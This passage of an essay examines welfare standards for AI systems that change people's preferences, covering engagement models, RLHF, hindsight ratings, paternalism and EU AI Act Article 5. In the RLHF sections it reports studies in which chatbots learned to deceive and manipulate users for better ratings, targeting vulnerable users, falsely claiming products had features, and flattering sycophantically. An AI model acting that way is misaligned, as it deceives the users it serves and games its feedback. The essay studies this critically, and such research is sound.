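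Penalties can also block the least controversial kind of help, the correction of false beliefs. The recommender study's method infers preferences from choices, so it would record any change in choices as a change in preferences. In the lightbulb experiment, information about running costs raised what people would pay for the efficient bulb by $2.30. A penalty based on those choices would penalize whoever supplied the information. Carroll and colleagues suggest modeling beliefs separately and scoring events as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This would exempt honest information from the penalty and remove the reward for deceiving her. But it relies on the debiased-preference standard, and so it has the same difficulty telling a false belief from an unusual taste.

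The recommender study treats a large departure from the safe courses as a reason to investigate, which is more cautious than imposing a strict penalty, and accepts that its measure will penalize some harmless recommenders. Used that way, the measure could alert a company that its app is changing people quickly, and someone else would judge whether the change resembles a good education.

### Preferences about being changed

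ParetoUD can also recommend influence that seems objectionable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his aim. A system can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three. ParetoUD recommends this because two units are better than one by every evaluation he could have. Yet by the evaluation he ends up with, Charlie scores his life at −5, compared with −1 if the system had left him alone. Most of the loss is anxiety, which doesn't count against the plan because the anxious evaluation includes the same anxiety whether he drinks one unit or two.

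The comparison leaves out how bad it is for Charlie to become anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations in their model can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. They suggest adding preferences about such changes, or *meta-preferences*, an idea they trace to the economist David George and to work by Franklin and colleagues (2022). If Charlie's original evaluation subtracted more than 1 point per step for making him anxious, the plan would fail.

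A meta-preference could also resolve the deadlock over autoplay. Ana's rankings of session lengths conflict, but she might object at all times of day to an app that makes her care less about tomorrow. Under autoplay, 120 minutes is worth only 0.75 units more to her than 60. If, while watching, she still counts the app's effect on her as a loss of at least 0.75 units, switching autoplay off is no worse by any of her evaluations. ParetoUD would then allow the switch even when autoplay is the baseline.

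George argued that most changes affect ordinary preferences and leave meta-preferences in place. When that holds, a person's meta-preferences can be used to judge the change in their ordinary ones. It plausibly holds for cravings, which people often have while wishing they didn't. It is less plausible for a chatbot that can discuss Ana's values with her. A few weeks of conversation about living in the moment might change both how she spends her evenings and her opinion of what the app is doing to her. Her meta-preferences would then be as much a product of the influence as her choices, and they would have no automatic authority, for the same reason that her choices about choices had none.

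### Welfare selectors and constructive alignment

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, uses market theory to study changing preferences. A classical theorem states conditions under which a government can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and letting people trade, but it assumes that each participant has one stable set of preferences. Perrier considers advanced AI systems whose choices don't fit a single ranking across contexts, and defines a *welfare selector*, a rule that picks which ranking counts in each context. For the selector to support a market outcome, it must rely on publicly verifiable features of the context, and the options that the participant could afford and would prefer to that outcome must be the same in every relevant context.

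Perrier defines the problem for AI systems, but the selector has a parallel in Ana's case. Suppose the proposed outcome is 60 minutes. Ana would prefer 30 in the morning, no other amount in the neutral evening, and 120 under autoplay, so a selector that switches rankings with the context fails the stability condition. A selector that always uses her neutral evening ranking passes, and so does one that always uses her autoplay ranking, which supports 120 minutes. The condition requires someone to choose a fixed rule, but it doesn't test whether that rule is good.

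Perrier also defines a *manipulation externality*, which does apply to people. It occurs when one party's action changes how another's preferences form, so that she prefers different options among those she can afford, and no price, compensation or system of rights covers the change. As with ParetoUD, the verdict depends on the starting point. Ana prefers 60 minutes in the neutral evening and 120 under autoplay, so turning autoplay on is an externality if the agreed outcome is 60 minutes, and turning it off is one if the agreed outcome is 120.

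The definition improves on a penalty for all change by exempting changes that come from public information or from a person's own "admissible learning". That could protect much education, although someone must decide which learning is admissible. The definition also exempts changes that leave the person with no affordable option she would rather have. An app that deepened Ana's attachment to what she already gets would therefore be exempt, even if it kept her from changing her mind later, an effect Carroll and colleagues would regard as lock-in.

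Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing the direction in which people's preferences develop, and reject the idea that a system should leave those preferences as it found them. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that people construct them through interaction with tools, institutions and one another. An AI system that people use every day will take part in that process. They propose that changes in a person's values should remain coherent, be ones she endorses on reflection, rest on sound beliefs, stay within limits on manipulation, and leave her with more power to act when the future is uncertain.

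This would explain the difference between therapy and autoplay better than a measure of distance can. A therapist who corrects a patient's false beliefs and helps her reach a life she endorses could meet all five conditions. But the conditions combine standards that conflict in other cases. If Ana endorses her morning plan on reflection, a lock at 30 minutes supports that plan but reduces her power to act in the evening. A designer would then have to decide whether reflective preference or opportunity matters more.

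Kanwal and Tran also argue that asking people what they want helps to form what they want. They cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate. The same applies to questions about endorsement, such as whether Ana is happy with how her tastes have changed.

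## The welfare standards inside engagement and feedback training

A designer who penalizes preference change has to decide openly which preferences count, but most of the systems people use every day are built without that decision. Companies tune feeds and chatbots to raise a number that users generate, such as minutes watched or the share of replies that get a thumbs up, and they treat whatever raises it as an improvement. In effect, the number becomes the measure of users' welfare, even if nobody at the company would defend it as one.

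Minutes watched are a form of revealed preference, so they are a poor guide to people's interests when the app influences how long they watch. A thumbs up records a judgment, but people often make it before they know how things will turn out. Some researchers have therefore tried other signals, such as what people say they ideally want or how they judge a conversation after seeing its results.

### When longer sessions mean less utility

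Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The host refills it to be kind, although the guest may have wanted it moved out of reach.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at one item after another, and two decision-making systems share control. System 1 is impulsive. With probability p, which they call the *moreishness* of the content, an item appeals to System 1, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise System 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v̄ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For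 every item she views, the user also forgoes W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

A session therefore has two parts. While System 2 is still interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. System 1 may then keep her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which give System 2 nothing and cost W each. If she opens the app, her average utility S and session length T are

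$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

System 2 foresees all this, so if the first expression is negative, she never opens the app.

The table applies the formulas to some invented content, with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
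| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third, although the user gains 8 units in one case and loses 4 in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user zero utility. In the example, this happens at p = 10/11, when sessions last 15 items. If p rises any further, the user stops using the app, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. This resembles the way heavy users sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

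Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

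These results measure welfare by System 2's preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat as the person's actual ones. That assumption is close to the long-run criterion and open to the same doubts. Their model shows what follows if Ana's reflective judgment is right and autoplay raises p.

A platform can use the model to help check what its numbers mean. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they had probably already had enough. The platform could also ask people how much longer they stayed than they wanted to, but it shouldn't simply minimize that time, because a person who avoids the app has no regretted use.

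Engagement counts as evidence of someone's interests only if the platform has some evidence that people stay because they still want what they are getting. Behavior alone can't provide that evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues note that interpreting people's response to a feature such as autoplay requires a prior view of what the feature does to them, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

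### Ranking by what users say they want

Twitter's own experiments had shown that its personalized ranking keeps people on the platform longer than a chronological feed does. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users also say they prefer what the ranking selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

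Participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the ranked *political* tweets lower, by 0.18. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations), and the tweets the ranking selected made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The ranking improved users' feeds by the revealed-preference standard but made the political part worse by their stated preferences.

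Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed built from stated preferences by choosing the ten tweets each participant had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side were rarer, while tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A user who wants to be well informed might regard such a feed as a failure, even though it consists of what she asked for. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, which may have included few civil ones from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility toward opponents and did not become more one-sided.

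The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. It depends on whom people follow, and people are more likely to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The chronological feed may therefore reflect some of the algorithm's influence, which would make the measured gap too small or too large.

When people are asked about their ideals in general, instead of individual tweets, their answers depend less on the impulse of the moment. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders based on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and compared them in an experiment with 6,488 people. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off and were more likely to think their time had been well spent.

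That is good evidence that the two signals lead to different recommendations and that people notice the difference. It is weaker evidence that following ideals serves people's interests, because people judge "time well spent" partly by whether they lived up to their ideals. Someone who thinks she ought to watch documentaries may consider an hour of them well spent even if she didn't enjoy it.

A stated preference is better evidence if the person knows what she would be getting and would give much the same answer at other times. Ana's answer changes between morning and evening, so it fails the second test. The app also must not have already shaped the answer. A person who has spent years with a feed that rewards outrage may sincerely say she wants more of it.

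### Approval at the end of a conversation

Chatbot developers rely heavily on ratings, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a preference model to predict which reply people would choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Many companies now add training based on written principles, but human feedback is still central. Companies could also train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

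*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why a developer might miss this. Suppose an honest reply earns approval from 70% of users, whether or not they are vulnerable, while a manipulative reply earns approval from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of others. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot treats everyone alike, honesty earns 70% approval and manipulation about 21%. If the chatbot can recognize the vulnerable users and manipulates only them, average approval is 70.4%. Training will favor this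 targeted manipulation because it scores higher, but the developer couldn't tell from a gain of 0.4 percentage points what had changed.

Simulated users can only show that the incentive exists. Later work has studied how real people respond to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on conflicts between people. Compared with participants who had talked to a less agreeable model, those who had talked to a sycophantic one were less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated the model's replies as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

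Being less willing to make peace isn't necessarily against a person's interests, since some people give in too easily. But Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user can't mark a reply down for leaving out something that hasn't occurred to her, so her approval doesn't show what she would have thought of the advice if she had known what was missing.

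*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from the measure of control that some assistants maximize and is closer to reflective preference.

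Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. They counted conversations in which the chatbot confirmed dubious beliefs, users left moral judgments to it, or it wrote personal messages for them to send. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

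To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made an inauthentic value judgment | Much lower |
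| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Much lower |

Nobody in the study rated the same conversation twice, so the lower half of the table doesn't show that users approve at first and change their minds later. The low ratings come largely from conversations in which the user had already expressed regret, for example when someone sent a message the chatbot had drafted, then came back to complain that it didn't sound like her. The researchers used such expressions of regret to identify these cases, so a link with low ratings was almost guaranteed. This method would miss a user who regretted the message but never came back.

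The second row matters more for training. Most people who had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, expressed no regret, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. Their approval was sincere, and it lasted because the chatbot had convinced them.

These comparisons don't prove that disempowering replies cause higher ratings. The researchers didn't know how the same users would have rated other replies, and people seeking relationship advice may be more generous raters, though the pattern held across topics. Users may also value handing over a decision, as patients do with a doctor, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be appropriate. Another limitation is that Anthropic employs two of the researchers and one of its models classified the conversations, although the model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95%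 of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random. The preference model therefore didn't show the bias that the thumbs-up data suggest, but training a chatbot to score well on it would do little to remove disempowering replies. The result is approximate because the model that judged which replies were disempowering was sometimes inconsistent.

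A user's approval at the end of a conversation is good evidence that the conversation helped her when she can already check what matters to her, such as whether a piece of code runs. It is much weaker evidence when the benefit depends on later events, or when the conversation has changed the beliefs she would use to judge the benefit.

### Ratings after the outcome

If ratings mislead because people give them too early, one remedy is to collect them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can raise its score by making her prediction too optimistic. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, simulates them. After the conversation, the user or a simulated user makes a decision, another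 model generates a plausible outcome, and the rating follows.

The difference can be stated exactly. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, θ her preferences, and EU her expected utility from what she goes on to do. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}\left[EU(s,z;\theta)\right],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[EU(s,z;\theta)\right].$$

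In the first formula, b(z) is her belief about the world, which the chatbot can influence. In the second, P is the simulator's estimate, which need not depend on anything the chatbot told her. The simulator may be wrong, but as long as it isn't given the conversation, the chatbot gains nothing by making things sound better than they are.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer couldn't. If the customer bought nothing, her *true utility* was 0. If she bought a product that lacked the feature she required, it was −1. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75. They trained small open models as the assistant and used a larger model to play the customers. With immediate ratings, satisfaction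 rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when none of them did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

Next, 200 people each shopped with one of two assistants, which differed only in this part of their training. Participants rated their assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

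| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have slightly preferred the assistant that misled its customers. The study also has two ratings of the same interaction by the same person, which Sharma and colleagues lacked.

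The welfare standard here is debiased preference, which corrects only a person's beliefs. The experiment suits that standard unusually well because the researchers told participants what to look for. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and sales talk could not change what the participant had been told to want. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes unfolding over several stages would need more elaborate simulations.

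Their formulas also assume that nothing changes what the person wants, since the same θ appears in both. When a chatbot changes θ as well as b(z), learning the outcome no longer corrects the rating. Suppose Ana values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening with a chatbot at 2. The chatbot persuades her to stay in, and over several months her values shift to 1 and 4. If someone then shows her exactly how those months went, she will say the advice was good, because by her new values she gains 3 units an evening, although by her old values she loses 3. A system trained on her later rating would learn to give such advice, just as the objective called final reward favored turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

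People's approval of a choice can rise afterward even when nobody tries to raise it. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. The effect is strongest when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when they are most likely to ask for advice. An undecided student who followed a chatbot's random choice of career might therefore be somewhat grateful for it later.

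A simulated evaluator that applied the values Ana had before she met the chatbot would remove the reward for changing her, but it would have the same drawbacks as initial reward. Hindsight therefore solves the problem of premature prediction but doesn't settle which version of the person should judge.

A person's later judgment is good evidence of her interests if she has learned what happened and judges it by standards that the system hasn't changed. A company could test for such changes by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers and later asking everyone to evaluate the same descriptions of evenings, some spent with friends and some alone. If the two halves answered differently, the chatbot would have changed its users' standards, and their approval of it would be partly a result of that change. The test would not show whether the change was for the worse.

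## Whether any standard avoids paternalism

If a chatbot has changed what Ana cares about, somebody has to decide whether the change was for the worse. If that person isn't Ana, the decision can look paternalistic. Economists have tried to avoid paternalism by deferring to people's own view of their interests, but every standard so far relies on some judgment that doesn't come from Ana's choices. Whether that makes a standard paternalistic depends partly on how people use that judgment.

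### Judging, restraining and overriding

A standard can be used to judge a person's situation, restrain a company, or override the person's wishes, and only the last use is plainly paternalistic. A regulator overrides Ana's wishes by having the app close after 30 minutes, whatever she wants. Forbidding the company to turn on autoplay without asking restrains only the company. A researcher who concludes that autoplay harms Ana may be wrong or presumptuous, but she can ignore the verdict and keep watching.

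The distinction is harder to apply when people want the influence. Suppose Ana likes autoplay and knows how it affects her evenings. The researcher's verdict takes nothing away from her, and a rule that makes the company ask first only requires her to tap once. But a complete ban on autoplay takes away something she wants, even though it applies only to the company.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this *impure paternalism*. His example was a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. A ban on pollution also restricts manufacturers, but Dworkin did not count it as paternalistic, because a factory's neighbors can't choose to avoid its smoke, whereas smokers can choose not to smoke. Banning a visible countdown is more like banning cigarettes, since Ana can turn the countdown off. Banning a system that secretly works out when she is least able to stop is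 more like banning pollution, because she can't avoid an influence she doesn't know about. If the company tells her about the system and she asks to keep it, a ban would override her choice.

Some definitions of paternalism are much broader. Thaler and Sunstein, as Hands quotes them, count a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence choices in a way that makes people better off by their own judgment. This definition would include telling shoppers the running cost of a lightbulb for their own good. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that giving people information and reasons leaves them in control of their decisions. They worried more about policies that exploit flaws in how people decide, even when those policies leave every option open.

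Their distinction counts against some attempts to protect Ana, such as turning autoplay off by default, which relies on her inertia just as turning it on does. A notice about how tired she will be, by contrast, gives her a reason to stop. The company has to choose a default unless it asks her, which is an argument for asking.

Judgments alone can also count as paternalistic. Thoma cites the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Anna Alexandrova, who define paternalism as failing to defer to a person's own view of her interests. By this definition, a researcher could be paternalistic just by measuring Ana's welfare by a standard she rejects. She can still ignore the researcher, but may be unable to avoid a policy based on the result.

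### What an outsider has to decide

Each standard leaves at least one question that an outsider has to answer, and in Ana's case the answer determines the verdict.

| Standard | What the outsider decides | One answer and its result | Another answer and its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous choice | What is ancillary | Autoplay is a frame, so her choices conflict | Autoplay is part of what she chooses, so nothing conflicts |
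| Unambiguous choice | Which choices are suspect | Those under autoplay, so 120 minutes ranks last | Those in the morning and neutral evening, so 120 minutes ranks first |
| Debiased preference | What counts as error | Only false beliefs, so 60 minutes is best | Present bias too, so 30 minutes is best |
| Subjective well-being | Which feelings matter | Those of the evening, so 120 minutes is best | Those of the next day too, so 60 minutes is best |
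| Opportunity | Which opportunities matter | Every option that exists, so a hidden stop button costs her nothing | Only options she could reasonably find, so she loses the short session |
| Inaction baseline | What inaction means | Showing the neutral prompt, so the system may not turn autoplay on | Leaving autoplay on, so the system may not turn it off |

These questions differ in how much an outsider's values can affect the answer. A short test can show whether Ana knew what time it was, and anyone can check the result, but no test can settle whether a tired morning should count against a film she was glad to have seen. She could answer that herself, though her answer may depend on when someone asks.

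### Desires as the standard

Thoma argues that an economist can make such judgments without imposing an outside idea of what is good for people. She begins with a dilemma for economists who correct people's preferences. If the corrected preference is an actual state of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment, which is implausible. If it is only what a person would want in ideal conditions, it may not reflect her interests now. Someone who had all publicly available information might not want to read, but that wouldn't show whether reading is in her interest while she lacks that information.

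Thoma's solution is to treat people's underlying desires as their interests. A person ranks options to serve those desires, so her ranking can be mistaken by her own standards. In one example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie for a worse snack because she doesn't know the pie contains no meat. An analyst who disregards that choice still defers to what she wants.

The burden of proof is high, so the analyst leaves options unranked when a person's choices conflict and no clear evidence shows a mistake. This gives Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* a rationale that doesn't assume an inner rational agent, because its gaps reflect vague desires and limited evidence.

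Thoma also considers a perfectly rational person who makes her choices consistent so that nobody can exploit her. A perfectly rational Ana might settle on 60 minutes every evening for that reason. But if her desires supported 30 minutes equally well, the decision would be arbitrary, and holding the real Ana to it would treat her interests as more precise than they are.

This account also answers an objection in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. As Thoma reports, they argue that if people construct their preferences while choosing, economists have no fixed standard for judging a choice. She replies that a person's desires can provide that standard even if the person had not ranked the options before choosing.

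Sugden objects that what matters to a person may depend on the moment. Thoma's account can partly accommodate this, since autoplay might only move Ana from one permissible weighting of rest and entertainment to another. The account helps less when an influence creates or destroys desires, as a chatbot might if it turned her against her friends. An analyst would then have to decide which set of desires to use.

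Thoma herself acknowledges another limitation, which is that her approach permits means paternalism. Whether that is acceptable depends on why economists defer to people. If they defer because people usually know what is good for them, clear evidence of a factual mistake removes that reason. If they defer out of respect for autonomy, or because rules must be justifiable to every citizen, it is less clear that a mistake is a reason to stop deferring. Thoma asks why someone willing to defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them should stop when they are wrong about how to get what they want.

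Judging that someone has made a mistake often doesn't require overriding her choice to act on that judgment. For example, somebody could tell the vegetarian what is in the pie and let her choose again. Thoma's worry matters most when explanation is impossible or doesn't work, and somebody proposes to decide for her.

### Errors of fact and disagreements about goals

*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's critique of the inner rational agent. As Sugden describes the reply, Bernheim counts only errors of fact or logic as mistakes, such as when Norma confuses pears with bananas.

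This makes Bernheim stricter than many behavioral economists about when an analyst may discount a choice for lack of self-control. He thinks complaints about weak willpower usually express disagreement with a person's goals, because someone who gives in to temptation is still acting on a preference. She may disagree with her own choice at another time, but that doesn't show which of her judgments is wrong. On this view, an analyst can't discount Ana's neutral evening choice just because it is impatient, so 30 and 60 minutes stay unranked.

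Facts can be hard to separate from goals, as in the dispute over whether people judge an investment better from its rate of return or its final payout. Bernheim suggests finding out what people would pay to have one converted into the other. A person who knows only the deposit and the interest rate may pay to learn the payout. If she would pay nothing to learn the rate once she knows the payout, her choices indicate that the payout is more useful to her.

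A similar test would offer Ana, during autoplay, a plain forecast of how tired she will be. If she would give up something to see it, that is a reason to give more weight to what she chooses after seeing it. But she may not give up anything for the forecast if she wrongly believes she already knows how tired she will be. Autoplay could also influence her decision about the forecast, so the test reduces the analyst's role without eliminating it.

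### What a planner would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman's best-known argument against paternalist policies is that planners lack the knowledge to correct people's choices for their own good. A planner would need to know what people really prefer, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, and what people already do to counteract them, all of which differ from person to person. If Ana leaves her phone in another room on weeknights, a limit on her phone use based on how she behaves with the phone in her hand may be too strict.

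Correcting one bias can do harm if that bias was offsetting another. Suppose another user, Ben, would gain 4 units of enjoyment from a second half hour and lose 3 to tiredness the next day. He wrongly expects to lose 6, but his present bias (β = ½) halves that to 3, so he stays and ends up 1 unit better off. If a planner removed only his present bias, he would value the half hour at 4 − 6 = −2, so he would stop and miss the 1-unit gain.

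*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an experimental study of information and paternalism, cites Friedrich Hayek on the knowledge problem. He argued that market prices bring together scattered knowledge that no central planner has. But the study also notes that markets depend on legal norms, which people partly design. So even if Ana's evening is left to the market, someone must still decide whether a company may turn on autoplay without asking her.

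The company may know far more than a regulator about how Ana responds, but it profits from long sessions, so it has little reason to use that knowledge for her benefit. Rizzo and Whitman's argument therefore supports rules that require little knowledge more than it supports leaving the company alone. To stop the company from labeling a 120-minute program as a 60-minute one, a regulator only needs to time the program. To choose a good default, it needs to know roughly what most users want. To set a fixed limit that suits everyone, it would need to know how much each user enjoys the app, how tired they get and how strong their biases are.

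### Why people restrict other people's choices

Planners also have biases. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in Cologne on how people use power over others' choices. In the experiment, 303 participants, called *choice architects*, decided which of three payments to make available to another person. One menu offered 15 euros in six months, 2 euros today plus 9 in six months, or 4 euros today plus 2 in six months.

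The architects could remove one or two options, and they could also send advice, so they didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed. The other person ranked all three payments without knowing which were available and received the highest-ranked one that remained, so removing an option couldn't spare that person the effort of resisting it.

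A person who prefers 4 euros today and 2 in six months to 15 in six months must value a euro in six months at less than about 31 cents today. Many people would call that unwise, though someone who needed 4 euros for dinner might have a good reason. In the main rounds, the architects removed the least patient option in 33% of decisions, the middle one in 12% and the most patient one in 5%. About 38% of them never removed anything. In 65% of the rounds with a restriction, the architects said it made the other person better off, and in about a quarter they said it made the person worse off.

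One part of the experiment tested whether the architects were trying to correct present bias. If so, they should have restricted people less when every payment was delayed by a week, because then no option offered immediate money. The architects expected people to choose more patiently with the delay, but they removed impatient options at least as often as without it. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the architects disapproved of impatience in general, not only when money is immediately available.

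The architects gave some weight to what others wanted. When they could see how people described themselves, they imposed more patience on those who said they were impatient and often regretted it than on those who said they were impatient and happy that way. The largest early payment they allowed differed by an average of 31 cents between the two groups.

When the architects knew little about the other person, they relied on their own ideals. Those who chose patiently for themselves imposed more patience on others. They also wrongly expected others to choose much as they would. Patient architects therefore set stricter limits than impatient ones without expecting those limits to affect people more often. Their opinions about real policies followed the same pattern, with people who drank less alcohol being more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

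A designer who applies the long-run criterion to Ana's app could make the same mistake. He may believe he is correcting her present bias when he is expressing his own view of how people should spend their evenings, and he may assume that most users share it. He could check by asking himself whether he would still want a 30-minute limit if Ana had chosen 60 minutes the day before. If he would, present bias isn't his reason. He could also ask users whether they are happy with their habits, since the architects adjusted their restrictions when they had that information.

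The evidence for this comparison is indirect. The architects made decisions about small sums for strangers and gained nothing themselves, while a designer's employer may profit from long sessions. A designer who picks a measure of user welfare also doesn't usually remove options. But the designer often knows little about individual users when choosing it, and the architects relied most on their own judgment when they knew little about the people affected.

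### A legal compromise in Article 5

The European Union's AI Act restricts those who supply or use an AI system and places no duty on the person the system influences. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the influence also meets the three conditions in the table.

| Condition | What it excludes | What a regulator still has to decide |
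|---|---|---|
| The system materially distorts behavior by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, or aims to | Honest advice that turns out badly | How much a person needs to understand |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Techniques that change no decision | What they would have done without the influence |
| The influence causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to | Manipulation that does good or only slight harm | Which losses count, and over what period |

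Requiring both impaired judgment and harm limits paternalism, because a regulator can't act merely on its disapproval of what people chose. If sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone into an eating disorder, she has been harmed, but nobody has impaired her ability to decide. If a chatbot makes Tonya feel guilty until she sees a doctor, it may have impaired her judgment, but it hasn't harmed her. Autoplay would probably be lawful too if Ana knows that it is on, how late it is and how tired she will be, because the law leaves it to her whether to keep watching.

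In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized an earlier version of the article, which the European Parliament had adopted that June, for leaving important terms undefined. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence and the absence of manipulation. Tests could establish much of this, but the last requirement would make the law circular if manipulation were defined as impairing informed decisions.

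Franklin and colleagues avoid the circularity by defining manipulation separately, in terms of a system's incentives, its intent and how much it hides its influence. They measure intent by a system's behavior, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the system thinks like a person. They acknowledge that secrecy is an imperfect sign of manipulation, because guilt trips can work even when people recognize them.

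They also wanted the prohibition to cover distorted preferences, since a change in what people want today may alter their behavior much later. Legislators kept the focus on behavior in the final Act, adopted in 2024. So if a chatbot slowly turns Ana against her friends, the prohibition applies only once the change affects, or is meant to affect, what she decides to do. Adding preferences would close that gap, but regulators would then have to distinguish distortions from ordinary learning.

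The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions don't bind courts, but they help explain how the Commission understands harm. The Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and judges its significance by factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. These factors help a regulator compare harms, but they don't determine whether a person's earlier or later view of the outcome counts when the two conflict.

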